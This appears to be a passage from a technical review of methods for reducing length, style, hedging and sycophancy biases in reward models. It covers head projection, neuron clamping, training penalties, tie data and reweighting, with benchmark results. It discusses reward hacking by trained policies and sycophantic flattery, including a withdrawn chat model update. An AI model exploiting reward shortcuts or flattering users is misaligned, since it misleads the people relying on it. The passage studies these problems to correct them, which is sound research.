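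Fein and colleagues found this pattern in real data. On AlpacaEval, Huang and colleagues' method cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, while the within-prompt correlation went from 0.10 to 0.12. For all four newer reward models, the corrected reward fell as responses got longer. On GSM8K, the correction lowered best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest loss, from 71.5% to 67.9%.

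Results on RM-Bench also suggest that the length regression overcorrects, replacing a bias toward elaborate answers with a smaller bias toward plain ones. The benchmark pairs good and bad answers in different styles, with the better answer more elaborate in the easy split and plainer in the hard split. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, applied the regression to the reward model FsfairX. Its accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the hard split but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the easy split, while overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

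### Hedged answers

Projection worked more uniformly for hedging than for length. Hedging a correct answer had lowered accuracy by 23 points on average. After Fein and colleagues projected out the hedging direction, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points in any model, and in DeBERTa and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it raised accuracy slightly.

After the edit, the reward models' preference for plain or hedged answers varied with whether they could identify the right answer, as a reward for hedging should. Before the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a plain correct answer to the same answer with a hedge in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark, even on questions where it scored a wrong option highest. Afterward, it preferred the plain version in 59% to 74% of cases on questions it got right and in 23% to 51% on questions it got wrong. The other models shifted in the same direction. Full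 projection makes hedged and plain answers score equally on average, so any remaining preference has to vary from question to question.

The projection also shifted preferences toward answers that expressed more uncertainty outside multiple-choice questions. On RewardBench 2, it changed the preferred answer in 257 comparisons across the five models. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in each answer from 1 to 10, giving the newly preferred answers an average of 3.3 and the previously preferred ones 2.4. Mean accuracy stayed at 70.1%.

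Accuracy can stay almost the same even when the size of the rewards changes. In one of the Skywork models, projecting out the hedging direction cut the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. Fein and colleagues interpret such narrowing as a sign that the projection removed inflated rewards. But under the KL objective, shrinking every reward gap to a quarter is equivalent to multiplying β by four. A developer who keeps the old β may therefore get a policy that has changed less, and may mistake weaker optimization for a better reward. Some training algorithms avoid this problem by rescaling rewards.

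Fein and colleagues also projected out directions for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice list. For DeBERTa on math questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3. In the newer models it fell by at most 2.9 points on any benchmark, and in a few cases it rose.

### How strongly to project

Fein and colleagues used α = 1 in most of their experiments, but a test of stated confidence shows how much this choice can matter. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model should give "high" the top score on questions it gets right and "low" the top score on questions it gets wrong. They measured calibration as the rank correlation between the top-scoring label and whether the model ranked the correct answer first. They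 then projected out a direction for each confidence level.

| | No projection | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full projection doubled the calibration of Skywork-Qwen-8B but more than halved that of the two Llama-based models, which had been the best calibrated at the start. Fein and colleagues expected the confidence directions in well-calibrated models to also carry information about whether an answer is right, just as a contaminated length direction carries information about quality. A half-strength projection improved the calibration of AllenAI-Llama-8B and left that of Skywork-Llama-8B roughly unchanged.

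At α = 1.5, the correlation is near zero for all five models. The head's weights along the confidence directions have the opposite sign and half their original size. A model that used to score "high" above "low" almost regardless of the question may now do the reverse, which would explain the near-zero correlation. No single value of α suits all the models, and finding a good one for each model requires questions with known answers.

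### Removing several directions at once

*HARVE* uses projection to correct how reward models score answers with particular flaws, rather than to remove one attribute such as length. Its benchmark covers 13 types of flaw, eight of them in legal and compliance questions. For each reward model, Liu and colleagues chose the three or four legal flaws on which the model did worst in the training data. They built one direction per flaw from the pairs that the model had ranked wrongly, and projected all of these directions out of the head. The table shows how often each model scored the good answer higher on test pairs, before and after the edit.

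| | α | Targeted flaws | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2% → 85.5% | 73.1% → 77.5% |
| InternLM2-reward-1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9% → 78.9% | 74.2% → 75.4% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 46.5% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 84.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 75.1% → 92.4% | 85.5% → 86.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 2.50 | 67.9% → 90.3% | 72.3% → 76.5% |
| FsfairX-8B | 1.75 | 57.5% → 87.0% | 75.7% → 76.6% |
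| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 1.10 | 65.9% → 84.4% | 91.2% → 89.6% |
| InternLM2-reward-20B | 1.60 | 73.2% → 88.4% | 82.8% → 80.9% |

Liu and colleagues put the average gain on targeted flaws at 21.1 points, though the figures in their table average 24.0. They also state that accuracy on the other flaws improved for all eight models, but in the table three models lost between 0.4 and 1.9 points. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM2-reward-20B each lost 4.7 points on general questions where a polished style hides an error. Accuracy on the other flaws still rose by about 1 point on average, so the damage was small.

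The chosen α was above 1 for every model. Along each targeted direction v, the new head's weight is (1 − α)(w·v). The original weight, w·v, is always positive because v comes only from pairs in which the model scored the hacked answer above the good one. Those hacked and good answers would tie on average at α = 1, and the good ones score higher on average when α is above 1. The edited head therefore penalizes whatever distinguishes the hacked answers, including any style they share. This penalty helps on the benchmark because the flawed answer is always the worse one. A good legal answer in the same style would also lose points, but the benchmark has no pairs that test for this.

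*HARVE* did better on the targeted flaws than fine-tuning each reward model on the same pairs mixed with ordinary preference data. The fine-tuning was light, with fewer than 180 updates and a frozen reward head, so the comparison doesn't show what thorough retraining could achieve. The edit also raised accuracy on the hard split of RM-Bench for seven of the eight models. Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so this gain is weaker evidence than one on a fully separate test.

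One experiment shows what can happen with a contaminated direction in real reward models. Removing only the style direction, built from long and short answers to different questions, lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 0.8 points. InternLM2-reward-1.8B lost 15.4 points on those flaws and 11.2 on the others. Removing only the part of each flaw's direction at right angles to the style direction gained 5.3 points, and removing the full flaw directions gained 16.7.

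Liu and colleagues' result doesn't require their explanation that reward hacking comes from interactions between directions. A linear head adds up contributions, so it contains no interactions. The accuracy gains still need not add up, because projecting out a mixture of two directions is a different edit from projecting out either one, and accuracy changes only when a score difference crosses zero.

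### Choosing edits for each dataset

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues published *BiasReducer*, which prepares a set of head edits in advance and chooses among them for each new dataset. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

The method first trains a sparse autoencoder on the embedding differences between chosen and rejected answers, with one coordinate reserved for each attribute. It trains the length coordinate, for example, to follow differences in word count and to change in the right direction when a language model lengthens or shortens an answer.

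The direction for an attribute is then C = Cov(h, z), the covariance of the embedding with the attribute's coordinate z across ordinary answers. The edited head is

w′ = w − λ · (w·C)/(C·C) · C

where λ plays the role of α. At λ = 1, w′·C = 0, and therefore Cov(w′·h, z) = w′·Cov(h, z) = 0. The edited reward is uncorrelated with the attribute's coordinate on the data that gave the direction. If z is simply 1 for answers with the attribute and 0 for the rest, C is a multiple of the difference of means, and the edit is the same as the projection of Fein and colleagues.

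Requiring zero correlation has the same drawback here as in *ODIN*. In the toy training data, the length direction is C = (0.24, 2.25), and projecting it out gives the head (1.87, −0.20). This head slightly penalizes length, even though people had ignored length.

To limit the damage, *BiasReducer* sets λ separately for each attribute, picking the value between 0.125 and 2 that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 ordinary preference pairs by more than 2 points. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the original reward varies with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. Computing these rankings requires answers and rewards but no preference labels. One version applies only the top-ranked edit, and another combines up to four.

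| Average accuracy of five reward models | Original | Fine-tuning (RRM) | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard split | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

With up to four edits, the gains are 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. RRM, the stronger of the two fine-tuning methods compared, trains the reward model further on extra pairs made from existing preference data. RRM beat *BiasReducer* on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models.

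The first two benchmarks cannot be used to detect overcorrection. In the hard split of RM-Bench, the better answer is always the plainer one. Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from human votes for the shorter of two answers, where the other was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. An edit that reverses the preference for length would therefore score better than one that removes it, and such a reversal is possible because λ can go as high as 2. The accuracy limit on ordinary preference pairs offers some protection, but it allows a loss of 2 points, and those pairs may themselves contain the bias.

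Using the autoencoder's own vector for the attribute, instead of the covariance direction, sharply reduced the gains from a single edit, to about half a point on each benchmark. The covariance direction includes everything that tends to accompany the attribute in natural text, which probably explains both its larger effect and its risk of removing something useful. The labels on the coordinates are also imprecise. The coordinates' average correlation with the text measures they were meant to follow was 0.55, and for one reward model the edit labeled sycophancy ranked first on RM-Bench's hard split, which tests style.

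Unlike *HARVE*, *BiasReducer* also tested the edited reward by using it to select answers and to train a policy. Both tests used RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model that had gained most on two of the three benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results and was told not to reward length or style. In best-of-N sampling with N from 16 to 256, the four-edit version selected answers that were 10% to 17% shorter than those the original reward selected. Claude judged fewer of them unnecessarily verbose and rated their quality equal or slightly higher.

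Liu and colleagues trained two language models with each reward using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. They then tested the models on 100 new prompts.

| | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessarily verbose | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
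| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Training with the original reward made both policies' responses longer. The edited reward prevented most of this increase in Qwen3-4B and made Llama-3.2-3B's responses slightly shorter than before training, without lowering the quality ratings of either model. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker, because the differences are only four answers out of 100 for Qwen3-4B and eight for Llama-3.2-3B.

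### Fixing neurons inside the network

All of these edits act at the end of the network, where the reward is linear. Shinoda and colleagues intervene earlier, on individual neurons, with a method called CIRM. It covers five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. CIRM records every neuron's activation at the last token for 500 RewardBench examples and finds the neurons that correlate most strongly with each feature, positively or negatively. When the reward model later scores an answer, CIRM sets each of these neurons to its median value over the 500 examples, so their values no longer vary with the answer.

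CIRM fixes about 21,500 neurons (1.7% of the total) in GRM-Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and 1,900 (less than 0.1%) in FsfairX. Most of the selected neurons are in the early layers. Later layers process the altered activations nonlinearly, so no change to the head can reproduce this edit.

CIRM had small effects on the reward models. On RewardBench pairs where the better answer was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy went from 77.9% to 78.0%, compared with 86.0% for the length regression of Huang and colleagues. On the hard split of RM-Bench, CIRM raised GRM-Gemma-2B's accuracy from 45.7% to 47.6% and lowered FsfairX's from 49.8% to 49.0%. Shinoda and colleagues stress that CIRM mostly avoids the losses that length corrections cause when the better answer is longer or more elaborate, but this would be expected of an edit with such small effects.

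The CIRM paper also used the reward models to label preference pairs for direct preference optimization. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on labels from the edited models instead of the originals, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM-Gemma-2B and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX. It is unclear whether a smaller length bias caused these gains. FsfairX chose the longer answer in 63.4% of its labeled pairs after the edit, compared with 63.2% before, and the trained policies' answers stayed about as long. A simple penalty per character produced higher length-controlled win rates than CIRM with both reward models (44.5% and 44.0%), but it lowered the ordinary win rates, while CIRM raised them.

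## Penalizing the shortcut while the reward model is trained

A developer training a new reward model can discourage a shortcut by adding a penalty to the loss or by changing the training data. General penalties keep the weights small or the embeddings stable without targeting any attribute. Targeted penalties act on a specific attribute, as ODIN's correlation loss does for length, and require a label for that attribute in the training data. Papers call both kinds "regularization", but a general penalty isn't designed to treat length differently from quality.

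### Why small weights do not remove length

The simplest general penalty adds λ‖w‖² to the loss, which discourages large weights in the reward head. If the penalty only halved every weight, every ranking would stay the same, and a policy would still move towards longer answers, though less far.

However, the penalty shrinks some weights more than others, which can favor length. Ridge regression, which adds the same penalty to the squared error of a linear regression, is a simple example. If a feature is uncorrelated with the others, its weight without the penalty is c/v, where v is the feature's variance and c is its covariance with the target. The penalty changes the weight to c/(v + λ), which multiplies it by v/(v + λ). At λ = 1, a length direction with a variance of 9 keeps 90% of its weight, while a quality direction with a variance of 1 keeps 50%. A feature that varies widely can change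 the predictions a lot with a small weight, so the penalty shrinks that weight less.

These factors change the toy head from (2, 1) to (1, 0.9). The wrong long answer B now scores 2.7 and the correct short answer A scores 1, so B's lead grows from 1 point to 1.7. If A and B are the only answers and start equally likely, the best policy at β = 1 gives B 85% of the time instead of 73%. Reward models use the Bradley-Terry loss and usually train the whole network, so the exact factors don't carry over. But the same problem can arise wherever embeddings separate long answers from short ones more widely than right answers from wrong ones.

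### Regularizing the embedding

A reward head starts with random weights, and training it can distort what the language model below it learned earlier. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to prevent this with a design called GRM (generalizable reward model). GRM keeps the language model's original output layer next to the reward head and trains both on the same hidden states, with the loss

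L = (1 − a) · L_rank + a · L_text

where L_rank is the Bradley-Terry loss and a sets the balance. In the simplest version, L_text is −log σ(b log π(y_w|x)), where π(y_w|x) is the probability that the output layer gives to the chosen answer and b is a constant. Two other versions use the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), but the simplest one proved the most stable.

The table shows accuracy for reward models built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They were trained on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. The other two test sets contain different kinds of prompts and answers.

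| Training pairs | Test set | Ordinary reward model | Ensemble of three | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 72.1% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4% | 76.8% | 79.8% |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 68.8% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 78.7% |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 73.0% |

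GRM improves accuracy most on unfamiliar data and when training pairs are scarce, but these tests don't measure how the reward varies with length or style. Yang and colleagues argue that the text loss keeps the model from overfitting to spurious features. That may be true of accidental patterns in a small dataset, but length can predict people's choices throughout a dataset, including its held-out pairs. In tests by Shinoda and colleagues, GRM-Gemma-2B, a reward model from the same project, got most of the hard split of RM-Bench wrong. This result shows that a strong preference for elaborate answers can remain, but it can't show whether GRM reduced that preference without a comparison to an ordinary model trained on the same data.

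Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, which Hong and colleagues proposed in 2025, penalizes the reward model when the rewards in a training batch do not add up to zero. If the rewards of a chosen and a rejected answer are m + d/2 and m − d/2, their sum is 2m, so the penalty acts on the overall level m rather than on the difference d, which a policy exploits. The same head produces both m and d, so the penalty can still lower the weight on an attribute that varies a lot between prompts, as length does. But it could also lower the correlation between reward and length, pooled across prompts, without changing the order of the answers to any one prompt.

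*reWordBench* (2025) adds a regularizer that trains the reward model to score an answer and its paraphrase alike. This also made the model more robust to many other changes in the text. But if the paraphrases are about as long as the originals, the regularizer does not penalize the model for relying on length.

### Making the reward independent of length

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a stricter goal, that changing an answer's length and nothing else should leave its reward unchanged. Testing this directly requires matched answers of different lengths, which are hard to obtain. They therefore enforce a consequence of the goal, which is that the reward should be statistically independent of length. They sort the training answers into bins by length and minimize

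L = L_rank + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

where P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m and the sum runs over all pairs of bins. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of f(r) in two bins for many smooth functions f of the reward r, and takes the largest squared difference. With f(r) = r alone, it would compare only average rewards. With a rich enough family of functions, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The penalty can therefore detect the curved relations with length that ODIN's linear correlation can miss.

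Independence between reward and length can be the wrong target when longer answers really are better, as can ODIN's zero correlation. Wang and colleagues also test a conditional version, which compares the length bins separately among chosen and among rejected answers, as ODIN does when it computes its length loss. In the toy training data, this version also gives no penalty to a head that rewards only quality.

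The conditional penalty worked much better than the unconditional one in a test of agreeable phrasing. The researchers made training pairs from questions in which the user tentatively suggests the correct answer. They put "Yes, you are right." in front of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. After PPO, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. Because the user's suggestion was correct, the test measures how often the policy uses a stock phrase, not whether it agrees with mistakes.

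For length, they trained policies on the Alpaca dataset with various penalty strengths. Both versions generally beat the starting model more often than an ordinary reward with a length penalty did. When the reward models ranked 50 answers to each prompt, a stronger MMD penalty moved shorter answers up the ranking. This is useful evidence because it compares answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't show whether the shorter answers were as good.

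The conditional penalty can also lower accuracy. In another experiment, the policies classified reviews as positive or negative after training on data that linked positive reviews to one topic, such as food. On Yelp reviews, the conditional penalty nearly eliminated the bias and raised accuracy to at least 97%. On IMDB film reviews that mentioned the topic, it reduced the bias but lowered average accuracy from 73.9% to 57.6%. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on the same IMDB reviews to 88.0% but left more of the bias.

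### Making an attribute unreadable in the embedding

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies its penalty to the embedding instead of the reward. Its method, DIR, uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only when the two are independent. The reward head receives only the embeddings, so its preference between two answers can't contain more information about length than the embeddings do. Training repeats four steps.

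1. Label each preference pair by whether the chosen answer is the longer one. Call this label b.
2. Compute the embedding difference Δh = h_chosen − h_rejected.
3. Train a small two-layer classifier q to predict b from Δh.
4. Train the reward model on L_rank + λ · I, where I is the average over pairs of log q(b_i|Δh_i) minus the average of log q(b_j|Δh_i) over all labels b_j in the batch.

The term I compares the probability the classifier gives to a pair's own label with the probability it gives to labels from the whole batch. If the classifier can't get any information about length from Δh, the two are equal on average and I is zero. The method is stricter than necessary for a fair reward, since a reward head could ignore length even if the embedding represented it clearly.

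DIR reduced the correlation between reward and length only slightly. Li and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Skywork's preference data and measured the correlation on RM-Bench. It was 0.533 for the ordinary model and 0.468 for DIR, the lowest of the methods they compared. The chosen answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the researchers see the ordinary model's correlation as a sign that the training objective itself favors such shortcuts. Much of the correlation could also come from differences between prompts, since RM-Bench mixes chat, code, math and safety.

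The results after PPO were more encouraging. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, the DIR policy's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline, and an AI judge preferred them in 54.3% of comparisons. Average accuracy on nine other benchmarks rose from 62.8% before PPO to 66.2% after. About three quarters of that gain came from one trivia benchmark, on which several other reward models also produced large gains.

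DIR can also target a phrase. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to answers in 80% of the training pairs and varied how often it appeared in the chosen answer. They then tested the reward models on unaltered pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected answer. A model unaffected by the phrase should be equally accurate on both sets. The table includes InfoRM, a general method that compresses the embedding without targeting a specific attribute.

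| Share of the added phrases in chosen answers | Ordinary: unaltered / phrase added | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% / 90.7% | 89.5% / 91.9% | 88.0% / 92.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% / 85.3% | 86.3% / 87.5% | 86.2% / 90.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% / 79.7% | 86.4% / 84.0% | 87.2% / 86.2% |

When the phrase usually marked the chosen answer in training, adding it to rejected answers lowered accuracy by 6.7 points for the ordinary model, 2.4 for InfoRM and 1.0 for DIR. General compression therefore achieved much of the improvement. In the middle row, the phrase did not predict which answer was chosen in training, yet adding it to rejected answers raised DIR's accuracy by 4.1 points, which suggests some caution about small differences.

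The penalties can also weaken each other. When 40% of the training pairs contained the phrase, penalizing length alone lowered the correlation with length from 0.481 to 0.424, but penalizing both length and the phrase lowered it only to 0.445. When the phrase was added to rejected answers, penalizing the phrase alone with DIR raised accuracy from 82.6% to 88.6%, but penalizing both raised it only to 84.4%. Still, the model with both penalties was the most accurate on RM-Bench overall.

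DIR was most successful with formatting. The researchers added training pairs in which a bold or list-formatted answer beat a plain one, about 2% of the data in total. The ordinary reward model then preferred bold text in 89.0% of test comparisons and lists in 92.5%. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. Deleting the added pairs reduced the bias equally well, but a developer can do this only if they know which pairs caused it.

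### Training on ties

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) explains how preference training gives weight to a spurious feature and proposes a remedy that needs no new loss. The paper analyzes DPO for a policy that is linear in fixed features. In that case, the DPO loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss of a linear reward head on a frozen embedding, so the analysis also applies to the head.

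Let Δ be the chosen embedding minus the rejected one, μ the average of Δ over all pairs, and Σ the average of ΔΔᵀ, the table of products of Δ's coordinates. As long as the score differences are small, the best weights approximately satisfy

Σw = 2μ

This approximation treats a lead of 2 points for every chosen answer as ideal. It reveals two ways for length to gain weight.

The first is mean bias, in which chosen answers are longer on average. In the toy data, the average difference in length is 0.96 and the average squared difference is 9, so a head that cannot detect quality gives length a weight of 2 × 0.96/9 = 0.21.

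The other is a correlation between differences in length and differences in quality, which Moya and colleagues call leakage. Suppose half of the pairs have the difference (2, 3) and half have (1, −3), again with coordinates for quality and length. Chosen and rejected answers have the same average length, but chosen answers have a larger lead in quality when they are longer. The solution is w = (1.33, −0.22), which penalizes length. The penalty lowers the chosen answer's lead in reward to 2 in the first half of the pairs and raises it to 2 in the second.

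More pairs from the same source don't help, because they leave μ and Σ unchanged. In simulations, the error from sampling shrank as the data grew, but the error from relying on spurious features leveled off. The weight on length does harm when the relation between length and quality changes after training, for example when a policy learns to write longer answers that are no better.

The remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the spurious feature, and to randomly label one answer in each pair as chosen. The toy answers A and C are both correct and differ in length by 3. The original head (2, 1) scores C 3 points higher, so its average loss on this pair is 1.55 over the two possible labels. A head that ignores length has the lowest possible loss, 0.69. Ties add nothing to μ, because their differences cancel on average, and they add to Σ only along the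 directions in which the tied answers differ.

Suppose a fraction a of the training data are ordinary pairs and the rest are ties. The weight on a spurious feature that is uncorrelated with the others is then multiplied by

a·v / (a·v + (1 − a)·s)

where v is the feature's average squared difference in ordinary pairs and s is the same quantity in ties. If v = s and 70% of the data are ties, the feature keeps 30% of its weight, while quality keeps all of its own. Ties thus act like a ridge penalty that applies only to the directions in which tied answers differ.

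The main test with language models used synthetic hotel choices. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, lobby size and three other irrelevant attributes only correlated with quality during training. Ordinary DPO chose the better hotel 92.3% of the time when the correlation held, 74.0% when it disappeared and 64.2% when it was reversed. With ties, the figures were 92.4%, 82.9% and 86.7%. The experiment trained policies on data with known quality, so it does not show how well ties work for a reward model trained on human preferences. RRM, a baseline in the *BiasReducer* comparison, trains reward models on similar neutral pairs, and it improved average accuracy on all three benchmarks in that comparison.

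The main difficulty with open-ended answers is knowing when two are equally good. In the comments on a post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, one participant pointed out that developers have access only to judgments of quality, which may share the errors of the original labels. The person who replied agreed that ties cannot make a model better than the judgments used to build them, but noted that ties from careful judgments can still reduce reliance on cues that sway hasty ones. Moya and colleagues say that near-ties also help, but they leave open how to construct ties automatically. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) addresses limited training budgets by selecting the ties that should most reduce reliance on spurious cues.

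### Reweighting the preference data

*Patterning in Practice* keeps the original preference pairs but gives some more weight than others. The method starts from a trained reward model and estimates each pair's susceptibility, which is how the loss on a benchmark would change if that pair had more weight. To estimate it, the researchers sample many versions of the model with slightly altered parameters. If the versions that fit a pair well also do well on the benchmark, giving that pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss.

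The researchers computed susceptibilities for the easy, normal and hard splits of RM-Bench. They then solved for pair weights that should raise the loss on the easy split, where a preference for elaborate answers helps, and lower it on the hard split. Finally, they trained a new reward model on the weighted data. A more detailed version set a separate target for each split in each of five subject areas. The table shows results for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B.

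| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between the easy and hard splits fell from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on the normal split, where both answers have the same style, fell slightly. The reweighting therefore changed the model's preference for style without improving its ability to judge content. The gains on RM-Bench are also somewhat biased in the method's favor, because the researchers chose the weights using the same benchmark. On RewardBench 2, which they did not use to choose the weights, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and 4.3 with fifteen.

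Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, the researchers could trace side effects to the data. When they reweighted with three targets, performance dropped sharply on safety prompts that the model should answer, and they linked most of the drop to a small class of training pairs. The weights also worked for the 2B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 without being recomputed, and partly for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that they reflect properties of the data as well as of one model's embedding.

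### How a penalized feature returns

A developer who knows the length direction p could penalize (w·p)² during training, but this may not remove the shortcut because the layers below the head are also training and can change where the embedding represents length.

In the toy example, suppose the penalty has brought the head to (2, 0), giving the length coordinate zero weight. The network can then change the embedding from (quality, length) to (quality + 0.5 × length, length). The four answers then score 2, 3, 5 and 0, as they did under the original head (2, 1). The head's weight on the old direction is still zero, so a test of that direction alone would suggest that the penalty had worked.

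*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) derives this behavior for a linear encoder and a linear head with a fixed projection between them. The projection blocks all gradients along the removed direction, so the old representation does not change. Every gradient step on the encoder points along the part of the head that remains after the projection. A new representation of the unwanted feature grows there, initially at a rate proportional to how much the feature would still help to predict the label. If length predicts people's choices, training therefore starts to build a new representation of length immediately.

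They observed the same process in an image classifier. In the training images, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the classifier could predict the labels from either the bird or the background. They found the background direction by difference of means, using 64 birds shown on both backgrounds, and penalized the classifier's reliance on it. Penalizing a fixed direction improved accuracy, but the background's direction in the embedding moved away from the penalized one. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps kept the penalty aligned with it, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%.

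The results also depended on the direction and the penalty. With a frozen encoder, penalizing the difference-of-means direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for a logistic probe's direction. A direction that works well for detecting an attribute may differ from the one along which the attribute changes the embedding. Some penalties apply to the attribute's whole contribution to the output, which for a linear head is (w·p)(p·h). Training can make this small by lowering the weight w·p or by removing the attribute from the embedding, so that p·h hardly varies. With one such penalty and a regularly updated direction, the embeddings of birds over land and birds over water merged.

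If the contrast pairs are not matched for quality, repeated updates could also remove some of the network's information about quality along with its information about length.

Removing a direction inside the network can hide an attribute without erasing it. When Fel and colleagues applied the erasure method LEACE at a middle layer of the image model, a new linear probe at that layer could barely detect the background. But a nonlinear probe still detected it with an AUC above 0.98, and linear probes could detect it again within the next two layers. A reward head that reads the final embedding could therefore still use an attribute that seemed to be gone at an earlier layer.

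Their experiments with language models had milder results. During DPO, they penalized the policy's reliance on a sycophancy direction, which kept sycophancy near its earlier level while preserving most of what the policy gained from DPO. This worked whether the direction was fixed or updated. The original direction's AUC for detecting sycophancy fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe detected sycophancy perfectly. They also trained policies by reinforcement learning with a probe's score as part or all of the reward. None of these experiments involved training a reward model on preference pairs. The derivation still applies in outline to a reward model whose lower layers keep training, but not to projection from a finished one, whose weights no longer change.

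## Why agreement is harder to remove than length

Projecting out a single direction made reward models much fairer to hedged answers and, in some cases, to long ones. The same method failed when Fein and colleagues tried it on agreement with the user. Whenever it clearly made a reward model less likely to accept users' mistakes, it also made the model less likely to accept their correct suggestions. Other researchers report reducing sycophancy, but several of them measured flattery or missing caveats instead of agreement with a wrong answer.

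### Agreeable tone and agreement with an answer

Suppose a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5. The reply "Brilliant question! It's 6" flatters the user without agreeing, while "5" agrees without flattering. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) draws this distinction and finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. An agreeable tone can also include apologizing when challenged or leaving out caveats the user might not like. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew both flattered users and validated their doubts, so calling it "sycophantic" was fair but didn't identify which behavior to correct.

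Praise seems to have its own direction, separate from agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used difference of means to find directions for praise and for agreement in the hidden states of several chat models. In the paper's main model, the praise direction was nearly perpendicular to the agreement directions at every layer, with cosines below 0.2. Adding the praise direction while Llama-3.1-8B wrote its answers changed the rate of praise by 39 percentage points, averaged over layers, and the rate of agreement by at most 8.

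Tone is also easier to isolate than agreement. A researcher can add a compliment to a response or delete a caveat without changing the rest, as in the contrast pairs for hedging. But a response that agrees with the user and one that disagrees must answer the question differently, and usually at most one of them is right.

Directions can still mix tone and agreement. Fel and colleagues compared three ways of building a sycophancy direction for a language model. The direction that best controlled whether the model gave in to the user came from contrasting replies that had explicit openings, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake", with replies that confidently disagreed.

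### What a reward model loses by ignoring the user

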